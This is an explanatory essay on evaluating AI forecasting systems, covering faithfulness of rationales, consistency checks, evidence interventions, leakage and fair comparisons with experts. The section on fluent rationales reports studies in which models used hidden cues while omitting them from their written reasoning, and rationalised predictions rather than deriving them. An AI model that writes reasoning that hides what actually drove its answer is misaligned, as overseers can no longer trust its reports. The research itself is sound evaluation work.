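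If so, a person who checks a hunch with a model may just get the same bias back. But a correlation across five subjects is weak evidence, and one of those subjects, technology, has only 16 questions. After ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, and the change was not statistically significant.

If traders and forecasters consult models before they answer, the consensus will already contain the models' forecasts, including their mistakes, and any information the models add will be harder to find. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but they were also moving towards the right answers. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear effect of the models.

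The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so some influence remains possible. It also compared forecasts from shortly before the release with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when probably few people were using a chatbot to forecast. Repeating the test on 2026 questions would be difficult for a different reason, because AI systems now forecast on the same platforms that supply the human consensus.

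## Does the stated reasoning determine the forecast?

Even a model that doesn't copy the market may not have reached its forecast the way its rationale describes. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a bill this year, and its main stated reason is that the speaker has scheduled the final vote for 10 December. If we then tell it that the speaker has postponed all votes until January, its forecast should fall almost to zero. If it falls only to 65%, the scheduled vote can't have been the real basis for the 70%.

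The stated reasoning determines the forecast if changing the reasons would change the probability in the right direction and by a sensible amount. A model can pass part of this test, for example if its probability moves in the right direction but by much too little.

A forecast can also depend on the evidence but not on the written reasoning. A model that receives ten news articles has processed all of them before it writes anything, so it may settle on a number first and then write an explanation. The number would change if the articles changed, but a reader who found a mistake in the explanation would learn little about whether the number was wrong.

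### Why a fluent rationale is weak evidence

A chatbot can write equally persuasive cases for forecasts of 20% and 80% on the same question, so a well-written rationale shows mainly that the model writes well. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers but left the cues out of their written reasoning. Later experiments found the same in models trained to reason at length, even when a hint had clearly influenced the answer.

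*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. It compared forecasts by models told to act as if they didn't know how past events had turned out with forecasts by models that really didn't know. The gap was largest for models trained to reason at length, although their written reasoning looked the cleanest. The paper suggests that their training taught them to rationalise predictions rather than derive them openly.

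*LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) labelled 1,456 rationales for football forecasts by whether they mentioned factors such as injuries, recent form and betting odds. It warns that these labels don't show whether a factor influenced the forecast.

Good forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, and then reason from there. Some critics say that models only average past cases and don't reason. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested a simple program that mostly checks how often a data series rose over past periods of the same length. Across 16 sets of ForecastBench questions, its average Brier score was 0.184, compared with 0.205 for a simplified copy of Bridgewater's design (lower is better). The copy followed fixed rules instead of using a language model, so the result shows that an average can be a strong forecast, but not that averages beat a model's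 reasoning.

Averages also have limits. In one of Wang's question sets, the program scored 0.111 on conflict counts but 0.251 on share prices, which is about the score it would get by always answering 50%. A forecaster needs judgement to choose comparable cases and to notice when they are no longer comparable. A rationale that consists of one well-chosen average can be good reasoning, provided a different past record would have led to a different forecast.

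### Comparing the rationale with the number

The simplest test is to read the rationale, estimate what probability it supports, and compare that estimate with the model's forecast. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a study of Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). BTF-2 is a FutureSearch benchmark of 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025, all of which resolved by the end of that year. For each question, FutureSearch stored about 10,000 web pages before the outcome was known. Models search these pages instead of the live web, so researchers can rerun a forecast without exposing the model to later news.

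Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 forecasts by Claude Opus 4.6. These were roughly the worst 5% by accuracy, plus the 5% that compared worst with a stronger system built by FutureSearch. The experts still judged most of them high quality, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. In some of these, the model produced a great forecast and then replaced it with a more conservative one.

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes the clearest case, a forecast of whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. Opus found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many, which gives 1.34 million. It called this ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a 25% chance of exceeding 1.3 million, but more than 2 million people voted.

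Because 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold, a probability a little over 50% would have been reasonable. An unstable ratio is a reason to move the forecast towards 50%, but justifying 25% required some reason to expect a ratio below 1.18. Nor was the 25% forecast numerical hedging, since a hedged forecast would have stayed above 50%.

Other examples from the audit are less clear. Opus gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, although its rationale described how this later happened, with the US sponsoring a resolution that endorsed its own peace plan. A forecaster can reasonably describe the most likely route to an unlikely event, so this doesn't prove a mismatch between the rationale and the forecast. Opus also gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, but it fell by about 5%. That forecast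 matched its rationale, and the fault was in the rationale, which had seven paragraphs on why the peso would fall and one bullet point on the election that reversed the trend.

An audit of failures can't show how often the model's forecasts depart from its own calculations. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

A fairer check would also cover successes. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) has a model rate forecasts on five aspects of their reasoning, including whether the stated reasons match the stated probability. On 170 forecasts, human raters gave similar scores on average. The forecasting models differed substantially in how well their reasons matched their probabilities. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasons produced the probability, because the model could have written the reasons to fit it.

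### Separating research from judgement

A forecast can go wrong because the model didn't find the important facts or because it misjudged them. To separate the two, Liptay and colleagues ran four models on BTF-2 twice. In the first test, the models did their own research. In the second, they all received the same research summaries and couldn't search. A lower Brier score is better, and a higher resolution is better:

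| Model | Brier score, own research | Resolution | Brier score, supplied research | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.056 |

Opus was the most accurate when it did its own research, but Gemini was the most accurate when all four models had the same material. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Opus led because it found better information. A model may also be better at judging pages it has chosen and read than at judging someone else's summary.

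The supplied research gave GPT-5.4 better evidence and helped it tell the events apart, but it turned that evidence into less well-calibrated probabilities. Its calibration error rose from 0.010 to 0.026, which made its Brier score slightly worse. When Grok did its own research, it had the lowest calibration error of the four (0.003) but the worst Brier score, because it could barely tell the events apart.

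Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, also found that models struggle to turn evidence into calibrated probabilities. After each of 345 questions resolved, their system reconstructed the events that led to the outcome, then checked whether a model's sources and predicted chain of events matched this reconstruction. With search, 64% of the sources cited in correct forecasts were relevant by this standard, compared with 62% in incorrect ones. When the models also had to draw a diagram of causes and effects, the gap was larger, at 63% compared with 48%.

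Adding diagrams didn't improve the answers, however. Search alone raised accuracy from 59% to 69%, but search with a diagram raised it to only 64%. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, and more explicit reasoning doesn't guarantee a better answer. The reconstructions are also imperfect, since human reviewers accepted only 68% of the 492 events they checked.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports the same combination in eight newer systems. Search improved every system's Brier score, but records of the systems' research showed that they repeatedly failed to weigh and apply what they had found.

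### What the better forecaster's rationales contained

FutureSearch's stronger system scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the BTF-2 questions, compared with 0.130 for Opus. To see how their reasoning differed, Liptay and colleagues had Gemini rank ten features of good forecasting by their prominence in each rationale. The features come from Tetlock's research on superforecasters. This table gives the share of rationales in which a feature ranked among the top three:

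| Feature | FutureSearch's system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how the forecast could turn out wrong | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Considering other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Allowing for unforeseen shocks | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

In an example from FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness*, an AI system put an 84% chance on the US Congress passing a temporary funding law that would run beyond 21 November. Its rationale then listed three ways this could fail, starting with a months-long government shutdown. Congress did pass such a law.

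These passages may have had nothing to do with the system's accuracy. Its designers gave its rationales a format with sections for the strongest arguments on each side, while the other models could write as they liked. The methods they list for improving accuracy include averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting for past calibration errors, none of which requires a list of objections. FutureSearch says it doesn't know whether the relationship is causal. To find out, it could run the system with and without the objections and compare the scores.

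### Consistency checks

A consistency check asks whether answers to logically related questions fit together. A forecaster who derives all the numbers from one picture of the situation should pass, while one who produces each number separately may contradict itself. Here are four checks on invented forecasts about a prime minister:

| Check | The model's answers | Rule | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
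| Negation | Leaves office by June: 40%. Doesn't leave by June: 45%. | The two must total 100%. | 15 points too low |
| Exclusive outcomes | Next prime minister comes from party A: 50%, party B: 40%, anywhere else: 25%. | All the possibilities must total 100%. | 15 points too high |
| Nested deadlines | Leaves by June: 40%. Leaves by September: 35%. | A later deadline can't be less likely. | 5 points |
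| Conditionals | Coalition partner quits: 30%. Prime minister leaves by June if it quits: 60%. If it doesn't: 10%. | The weighted average must equal the 40% above. | 15 points too low |

In the last row, the weighted average is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. The model's answers about the coalition therefore imply a 25% chance that the prime minister leaves by June, but its direct forecast was 40%. The coalition can't have affected that forecast in the way those answers imply.

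A failed check proves that at least one number is wrong, even before the outcome is known. But a forecaster can pass and still be useless. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question passes the checks on negation, deadlines and conditionals. It fails the check on exclusive outcomes when there are more than two, since three answers of 50% add up to 150%.

For the same reason, mutually exclusive outcomes can help detect numerical hedging. Suppose exactly one of five candidates will win, and a model moves each probability a fifth of the way towards 50%. Each stated probability is then 0.8 times the original plus 10 points, so the five add up to 80 + 50 = 130%. With only two outcomes, the total is 80 + 20 = 100%, so the negation check doesn't reveal the hedging. Totals above 100% can also arise because a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, as OptimismBench's paired questions showed,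 but that fault should also appear in the negation check. If a model passes the negation check and its five-way totals are still too high, hedging is the more likely cause.

### Does consistency go with accuracy?

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compared nine AI agents on 1,430 questions from BTF-3, the successor to BTF-2. It looked for implausible combinations of forecasts as well as strict contradictions. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts don't contradict each other, but they imply an 88% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia invades any European country other than Ukraine.

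A reviewing model searched for such combinations and revised the forecasts, and FutureSearch measured inconsistency by the size of the revisions. The reviewer changed the forecasts of the most accurate agent, which used Claude Opus 5, by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question, and those of the least accurate, which used Claude Sonnet 5, by 2.04. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The revisions improved every agent's Brier score, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four of the gains were statistically significant.

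The correlation is impressive, but the size of the changes doesn't measure consistency alone. It also depends on the reviewer's judgement about the world, such as that an invasion of Austria is unlikely. Weaker forecasts may have needed larger changes partly because they were wrong, not only because they contradicted each other. Nine agents are also a small sample, and some of them use the same underlying model.

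In eight revisions, the reviewer itself reached one number in its written reasoning but recorded another, nearly always just the first digit, so an intended 35% would have become 3%. FutureSearch corrected these errors, but they show that a mismatch between reasoning and forecast can be a clerical error rather than caution.

### Making forecasts consistent

Yuan and colleagues measured logical contradictions in GPT-5.1's forecasts and developed a method for removing them. The model's probabilities for an event and its opposite typically summed to about 22 points more or less than 100% (root mean square), and its totals for mutually exclusive outcomes were off by about 47 points. FutureSearch says frontier agents rarely fail such logical checks outright, so the size of the problem probably depends on the system.

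Repairing a contradiction between forecasts is hard because it can make one of them less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. These can't both be right. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction, and it brings both forecasts closer to the truth if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct and the change makes it wrong.

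Yuan and colleagues use the rationales to decide which number to change. Their method works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 takes a forecasting question and writes related ones, including its opposite, rival outcomes, and broader or narrower versions.
2. GPT-5.1 researches and answers each question separately.
3. A smaller model reads all the answers and rationales in the group, about seven on average, and gives a revised probability for each question. Its training rewarded accuracy and consistency, and penalised large departures from the original forecasts.

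They tested the method against several alternatives. In this table, negative numbers are improvements, and the last column covers errors in totals that should be 100%:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in errors in totals |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Full method without the rationales | −2.7% | −82% |
| Full method without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Ten answers to the same question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |
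| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 with instructions to reconcile the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

Consistency alone did little to improve accuracy. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction when told to, but its forecasts got worse. The full method was just as accurate without its reward for consistency. By contrast, removing the rationales eliminated most of the gain. The full method's lead over a plain average of ten runs could have been due to chance (p = 0.21).

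So the rationales contained useful information that the original forecasts didn't fully reflect, which shows that a rationale can be worth reading even when its forecast is poor. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 ignored its own reasoning. Some of the information may have come from the other searches in the group, which GPT-5.1 hadn't seen when it made a particular forecast, and the smaller model had also learned from past outcomes.

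### Changing the evidence

An evidence intervention directly tests whether a reason affects the forecast. The researcher changes one important fact, keeps the question and all the other documents the same, and asks for a new forecast. For the bill at the start of this section, one version would include the vote scheduled for December, another would leave it out, and a third would say that the speaker had postponed all votes until January. A fourth could change an irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's home town, to show how much the forecast moves even when nothing relevant has changed.

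Each version needs several runs. On 200 difficult BTF-2 questions, repeated forecasts by Opus had an average standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 11 points (8 × √2) even if nothing had changed. Averaging eight runs of each version reduces this to 4 points.

How much a forecast should change also depends on where it started. Under Bayes' rule, a fact that multiplies the odds by four moves a forecast from 20% to 50%, but from 90% to only 97%. A small change near 0% or 100% may therefore be correct.

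Models usually move their probabilities in the right direction when given new evidence. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested 15 models and settings, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short descriptions of everyday scenes. For each scene, the model gave a probability after a sentence that supported the conclusion and, separately, after one that weakened it. For instance, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. Half the difference between the two probabilities is the average movement in the right direction, which was between 16 and 29 percentage points for every model and setting.

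Putting "Someone said that" before the same sentence reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 cases. A smaller movement is reasonable for hearsay, but in many of the tests hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to justify. Nobody knows the correct size of the change for these scenes, so Jhang doesn't say whether the models reacted too much or too little.

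There is some evidence that models react too little to news on real forecasting questions. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, asked models for a forecast before and after showing them a news item, and used human forecasters' revisions as the reference. The models often revised their forecasts in the right direction, but by much too little. The comparison is imperfect, as Jhang points out, because the researchers didn't control whether the news made an outcome more or less likely, and one item could cover several events. The human forecasters may also have been responding to other news from the same period.

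Models can overreact in other settings. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments and revised their beliefs as results came in. Their revisions were larger than a rational agent's would be, especially the first one.

The principle behind that study would also work for forecasts. A rational forecaster can't predict the direction of their own next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. If a model's forecasts tend to keep moving the same way after each piece of news, such as from 30% to 40% to 50%, it is probably reacting too little. If they tend to jump and then fall back, it is probably reacting too much. The pattern has to hold across many questions, since a single run of revisions in one direction can easily happen by chance.

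### Does the written reasoning follow the evidence?

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence given to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained to forecast from news articles, then checked both its forecast and its written reasoning. The model answered open-ended questions with a short answer and a probability that the answer was right.

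Removing one article at a time produced 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the stated probability changed by more than five points. In 107 of the 460 (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally did between runs, so a reader would have had no sign that the missing article mattered.

The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers averaged only three runs per version, so some of the changes in probability may have been random. They measured changes in the reasoning by text similarity, which could miss a small but important edit.

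The model disclosed the influence of misleading evidence much more often. When the researchers added one invented article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted the article and mentioned it in 81% of cases. It mentioned but resisted the article in 15%, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. The stated reasoning was therefore usually accurate about what influenced the forecast, but the model's judgement was poor because it treated almost any plausible article as strong evidence.

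In a further test, Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the model answer immediately, without written reasoning, and compared this with its usual answer after reasoning. The two answers matched on 67% of the main test questions, and the stated confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points and corrected just 4% of the wrong immediate answers.

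For this model, the articles largely determined the forecast and the written reasoning added little. That may not apply to systems that do their own research, because their reasoning also determines what they search for. One BTF-2 question asked whether Brazil's lower house would pass a recycling and waste bill by the end of 2025. Opus ran 17 searches about the bill's number and progress but none about the UN climate summit that Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a reason to pass the bill. Opus gave a 30% chance, and the bill passed 12 days before the summit.

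In a second run, Opus happened to find the information about the summit but gave only 35%, a change of five points from its first forecast. FutureSearch's stronger system treated the summit as a powerful reason for the bill to pass and gave 70%. The two Opus runs are an accidental test of how much the decisive fact changed its forecast. Other things also differed between the runs, so the result is only suggestive, but better research alone clearly didn't fix this forecast.

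### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a recession if the Democrats win the next election. It resembles an evidence intervention, except that the user states the new fact in the question instead of editing documents. Many people want this kind of forecast from an analyst because they need to know how a decision would change the outcome.

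According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found them significantly less accurate than on ordinary ones. The models seemed not to fully understand the idea of a condition. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but they wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. Companies including FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic already sell conditional forecasts, so users are relying on them before anyone has measured their accuracy well.

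Telling models to reason with conditional odds hasn't helped either, at least with older models. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, a 2025 comparison of prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions, tested a superforecaster's instructions for this kind of reasoning and found that they worsened the models' Brier scores by about 0.023.

Conditional forecasts are slow to score because the condition has to come true first. If it has a 10% chance, nine out of ten such forecasts, on average, can't be scored. The weighted-average check described above can detect contradictions sooner, but it can't show that the conditional probabilities are right.

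Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer the user's real question. Alexander gives the example of voters who blame a Republican president for a bad economy. Suppose there's a 50% chance of a recession before the election, and any recession continues into the next year whoever wins. The Democrats have an 80% chance of winning with a recession and 40% without one. The chance of a recession next year is then 0.40/0.60 = 67% if the Democrats win, and 0.10/0.40 = 25% if the Republicans win. Both forecasts are correct even though the election has no effect on the economy in this example.

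A causal forecast would compare the two election results while holding the earlier economy fixed, and would show no difference. Alexander suggests that AI systems could do this by combining many conditional forecasts, with a separate branch for each combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would need 1,024 branches, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a model.

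Researchers can't rerun an election to see the effect of changing one decision, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times, then compare the true effect of that decision with a model's forecast. The game is simpler than real politics, but it may show how much less accurate models are on conditional and causal questions than on ordinary ones.

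## How to run a fair comparison with experts

Suppose a research institute wants to know whether a model's policy analysis is blander or more hedged than experts' analysis. It writes 200 questions, such as "Will parliament pass the pension bill by 30 June?", and recruits 40 policy specialists. Each specialist answers 20 questions in their own field, so that four experts answer every question. The institute also runs the model four times on each question. Every answer includes a probability and a 500-word essay.

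### Matching the conditions

The experts and the model should get the same question, word for word, including the rules for what counts as Yes. They should also answer on the same day, since an expert who answers a week later has an extra week of news.

Unanswered questions can distort the result. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ranked individual Pros and bots by their total points. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 questions and averaged 23.2 points on them, a higher average than six of the Pros. It came 15th largely because of the questions it didn't answer. Ranking by average wouldn't have been entirely fair either, because those 71 questions may have suited it.

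If the model searches the web while the experts work from memory, the study will compare research as well as judgement. The institute could first give the model and the experts the same dossier and collect a forecast from each, then let them do their own research and revise that forecast. The first forecast tests judgement on equal evidence, and the second is closer to what a client would receive. The dossier should leave out market prices and other people's forecasts, which either side could copy.

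The institute can't give experts and models equal time, because a model finishes in minutes. It can instead set and publish a limit for each, perhaps two hours per question for an expert and $10 for a model run.

The experts and the model should get the same instructions. Telling only the model to discuss counterarguments, or to put extra weight on the status quo, could produce the caution the study is meant to detect. The essays should be about the same length, say 450 to 550 words, because longer ones have more room for details and qualifications.

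A prize for only the best forecaster encourages experts to gamble, which could make them look bolder than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) quotes the winner of a 2022 contest, who chose answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each one. Paying every expert according to their Brier score avoids this incentive.

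### One expert against ten runs

Comparing a single expert with an average of several model runs can make the model look hedged when it isn't. Suppose half of the events in a study happen. An expert always says 80% or 20%, and is on the right side of 50% four times out of five. Each run of the model also says 80% or 20% and is right equally often, but the runs make their mistakes independently. The expert and each run are then perfectly calibrated.

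For an event that happens, about eight of ten runs say 80% and two say 20%, so their average is about 68%. The expected results are:

| Forecast | Average distance from 50% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 30 points | 0.160 |
| One model run | 30 points | 0.160 |
| Average of ten model runs | 18 points | 0.108 |
| Average of ten equally good, independent experts | 18 points | 0.108 |

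Someone who compared one expert's forecast with the average of ten model runs would find the model's forecast much more hedged, although each run was as confident as the expert. The average would also be more accurate, and they might credit the model with better judgement when the improvement came entirely from averaging.

The average is too close to 50%, as averages of human forecasts also tend to be. When it is above 50%, the event happens 99% of the time. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

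The size of the effect depends on how much the forecasts disagree. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). For the ten-run average, this formula gives 0.212, but the actual score is 0.108. The difference, 0.104, is twice the typical variance of the ten forecasts around their average. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the general form of this result.

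Real runs of one model share much of their evidence, so their forecasts differ less and the effect is smaller. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* points out that if the individual runs are overconfident, their average may be overconfident too.

The institute should therefore compare single runs with single experts, and the average of four runs with the average of four experts. To compare individuals, it should score the four runs separately and then average the scores. This measures how well a typical single run performs, more precisely than scoring one run would. Averaging the forecasts before scoring them would instead measure how well the four runs perform as a group.

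### Leakage of known outcomes

The institute could get its results much sooner by using last year's questions, but some of the outcomes may be in the model's training data or turn up in its searches. This is called leakage, and it can make the model look more accurate and less hedged than it is.

Suppose a model would give a bill a 60% chance of passing if it knew nothing of later events, but a trace of later news in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%. The bill passed, so the squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.16 to 0.04, and a cautious forecast becomes a fairly bold one. In general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the actual outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its squared error, according to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026).

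Telling the model to forget what it knows doesn't solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, this instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training and those whose outcomes they couldn't.

Questions that resolved after the model's training data ended are safer to use, but the published cutoff dates aren't exact. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. They asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it said it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, because in October the press was already discussing a November visit.

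Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff isn't a reliable test for leakage. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, the usual sign of leakage, probably because models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff.

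Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's forecasts with those that related models had made live, before the outcomes were known. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 Brier points larger on questions that resolved shortly before its December 2025 cutoff than on those that resolved shortly after. Leakage probably explains some of this difference, which is much larger than most of the gaps between models and experts that a study would look for.

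Web search can also leak later information, even with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used Google's filter to look for pages published before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. One such page was a 2016 article whose list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.

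On 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer, a model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. A score of 0.242 is little better than a coin flip, so the leak made the model look like a good forecaster. The effect would be smaller on an ordinary set of questions.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model can deduce that the answer is No from the fact that the question had resolved by 2025.

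Live questions avoid all these problems because nobody knows the outcomes when the experts and the model answer. The institute should archive the forecasts publicly straight away, hide the experts' answers from the model, and wait for every question's deadline before scoring. When waiting is impractical, a frozen collection of old web pages is a reasonable substitute, but *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cautions that researchers need to check whether results from such collections match live performance.

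### How many questions it takes

A study with 200 questions is too small to detect most plausible differences in accuracy. To compare one model with one expert, subtract the expert's squared error from the model's on each question. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences, and δ the smallest average gap that the study should be able to detect. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then simplifies to

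n ≈ (2.8σ/δ)².

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. If σ is 0.15 and δ is 0.01, the study needs 42², or about 1,760 questions. The value of σ is an assumption, and the institute should estimate it from a pilot, because it matters a great deal:

| Gap to detect | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.25 |
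|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 784 questions | 1,764 | 4,900 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 441 | 1,225 |
| 0.03 | 87 | 196 | 544 |

With σ at 0.15, a study of 200 questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.03. An otherwise calibrated forecaster would have to put every probability 17 points too close to 50% to score that much worse. Hedging by ten points worsens the score by 0.01, so the study would probably miss it.

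A calibration chart has the same problem. If 40 of the 200 forecasts are close to 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster could still see anywhere from about 56% to 84% of those events happen.

Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* uses a simulation to show how luck can affect scores. One forecaster always knew the true probabilities, and another's forecasts were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. With 50 questions, the worse forecaster got the better score about 24% of the time.

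These figures hold only if the questions are independent, and policy questions often aren't. If 50 of the 200 depend on the same election, a forecaster who treats one result as certain will do very well or very badly on all 50. A single lucky guess could make a bold forecaster look skilled. Miller shows how to correct the margin of error for groups of related questions. On one reading test, the correction tripled the margin, and a study would need nine times as many questions to bring it back down.

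Running the model more often on each question can reduce only the noise that comes from differences between runs. Adding questions on unrelated subjects is usually better. The institute could reach 1,760 questions by asking roughly 200 in each of nine rounds, and it wouldn't need to collect essays in every round.

### Ranking tasks

A ranking task tests whether a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, without asking for probabilities. The forecaster might say which of two bills is more likely to pass, or rank 30 bills from most to least likely. Someone who moves every probability towards 50% but keeps them in the right order will rank the bills as well as a bold forecaster would.

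Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used this approach in a tournament using projects from Kickstarter, a site where the public funds new products. They chose 30 American technology projects that were still raising money and had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarized each project's page in about 500 words, leaving out the project's name and the amount raised so far.

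Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, and chose the project it expected to raise more. This made 870 comparisons, and the number of wins determined each project's rank. The same 870 comparisons were shared among 346 managers recruited online, each making three. Three investors with MBA training instead ranked all 30 projects directly, using printed summaries.

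Csaszar and colleagues took care to keep AI out of the human answers. The investors worked on camera, and the managers' materials contained invisible text that would make a chatbot use telltale words. They collected all the forecasts within 72 hours and archived them before the outcomes were known. These were the results:

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order |
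|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best models could clearly tell the projects apart. A preregistered repeat with 26 other projects and no human forecasters gave similar, slightly lower results. The comparison with experts is less certain. Gemini's lead over the best investor wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and the investors were current students or recent graduates, though they had relevant work experience.

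The tournament was also uneven because each model's ranking combined 870 pairwise judgements, with each project appearing in 58 of them, while each investor's ranking came from one attempt. The comparison would have been fairer if the investors had also compared pairs, or if each model had ranked the whole list in one go.

The choice of measure also matters. The best investor's full ranking was more accurate than the managers', but the investor's top five projects raised only 50% as much as the actual top five, while the managers' top five raised 85% as much. A fund that could back only five projects would have done better with the managers' list.

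The institute can get a similar measure from its probability forecasts by pairing each event that happened with each one that didn't, then calculating the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the event that happened. If 80 of the 200 events happen, there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. If the model matches the experts on this measure but has a worse Brier score, the likely problem is how it turns evidence into probabilities. It could be hedging or overconfident, and only calibration can distinguish the two.

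### Rating the essays blind

For the essays, the institute could randomly choose one expert essay and one model essay on each question, and have three specialists who didn't write on that question rate both without knowing who wrote which. Before that, an assistant should put all the essays into paragraphs in the same font, without headings, bullet points or bold type. The assistant shouldn't use a model to smooth the prose, since paraphrasing can change how certain a claim sounds.

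Readers may still recognise AI writing. After rating each essay, they should guess whether an expert or an AI wrote it, so that the institute can check if the results also hold for the essays they misidentified.

A single score for quality would mix up hedging and blandness, so the readers should give three ratings from 1 to 7:

- **Qualification:** 1 means far too hedged for the evidence in the essay, 4 means about right, and 7 means far too confident.
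- **Specificity:** 1 means the essay would fit almost any country or bill, and 7 means its argument depends throughout on facts about this one. The subject-swap test can help readers decide.
- **Insight:** 1 means an informed reader would already have thought of everything in the essay, and 7 means it makes an important and convincing point that they had missed.

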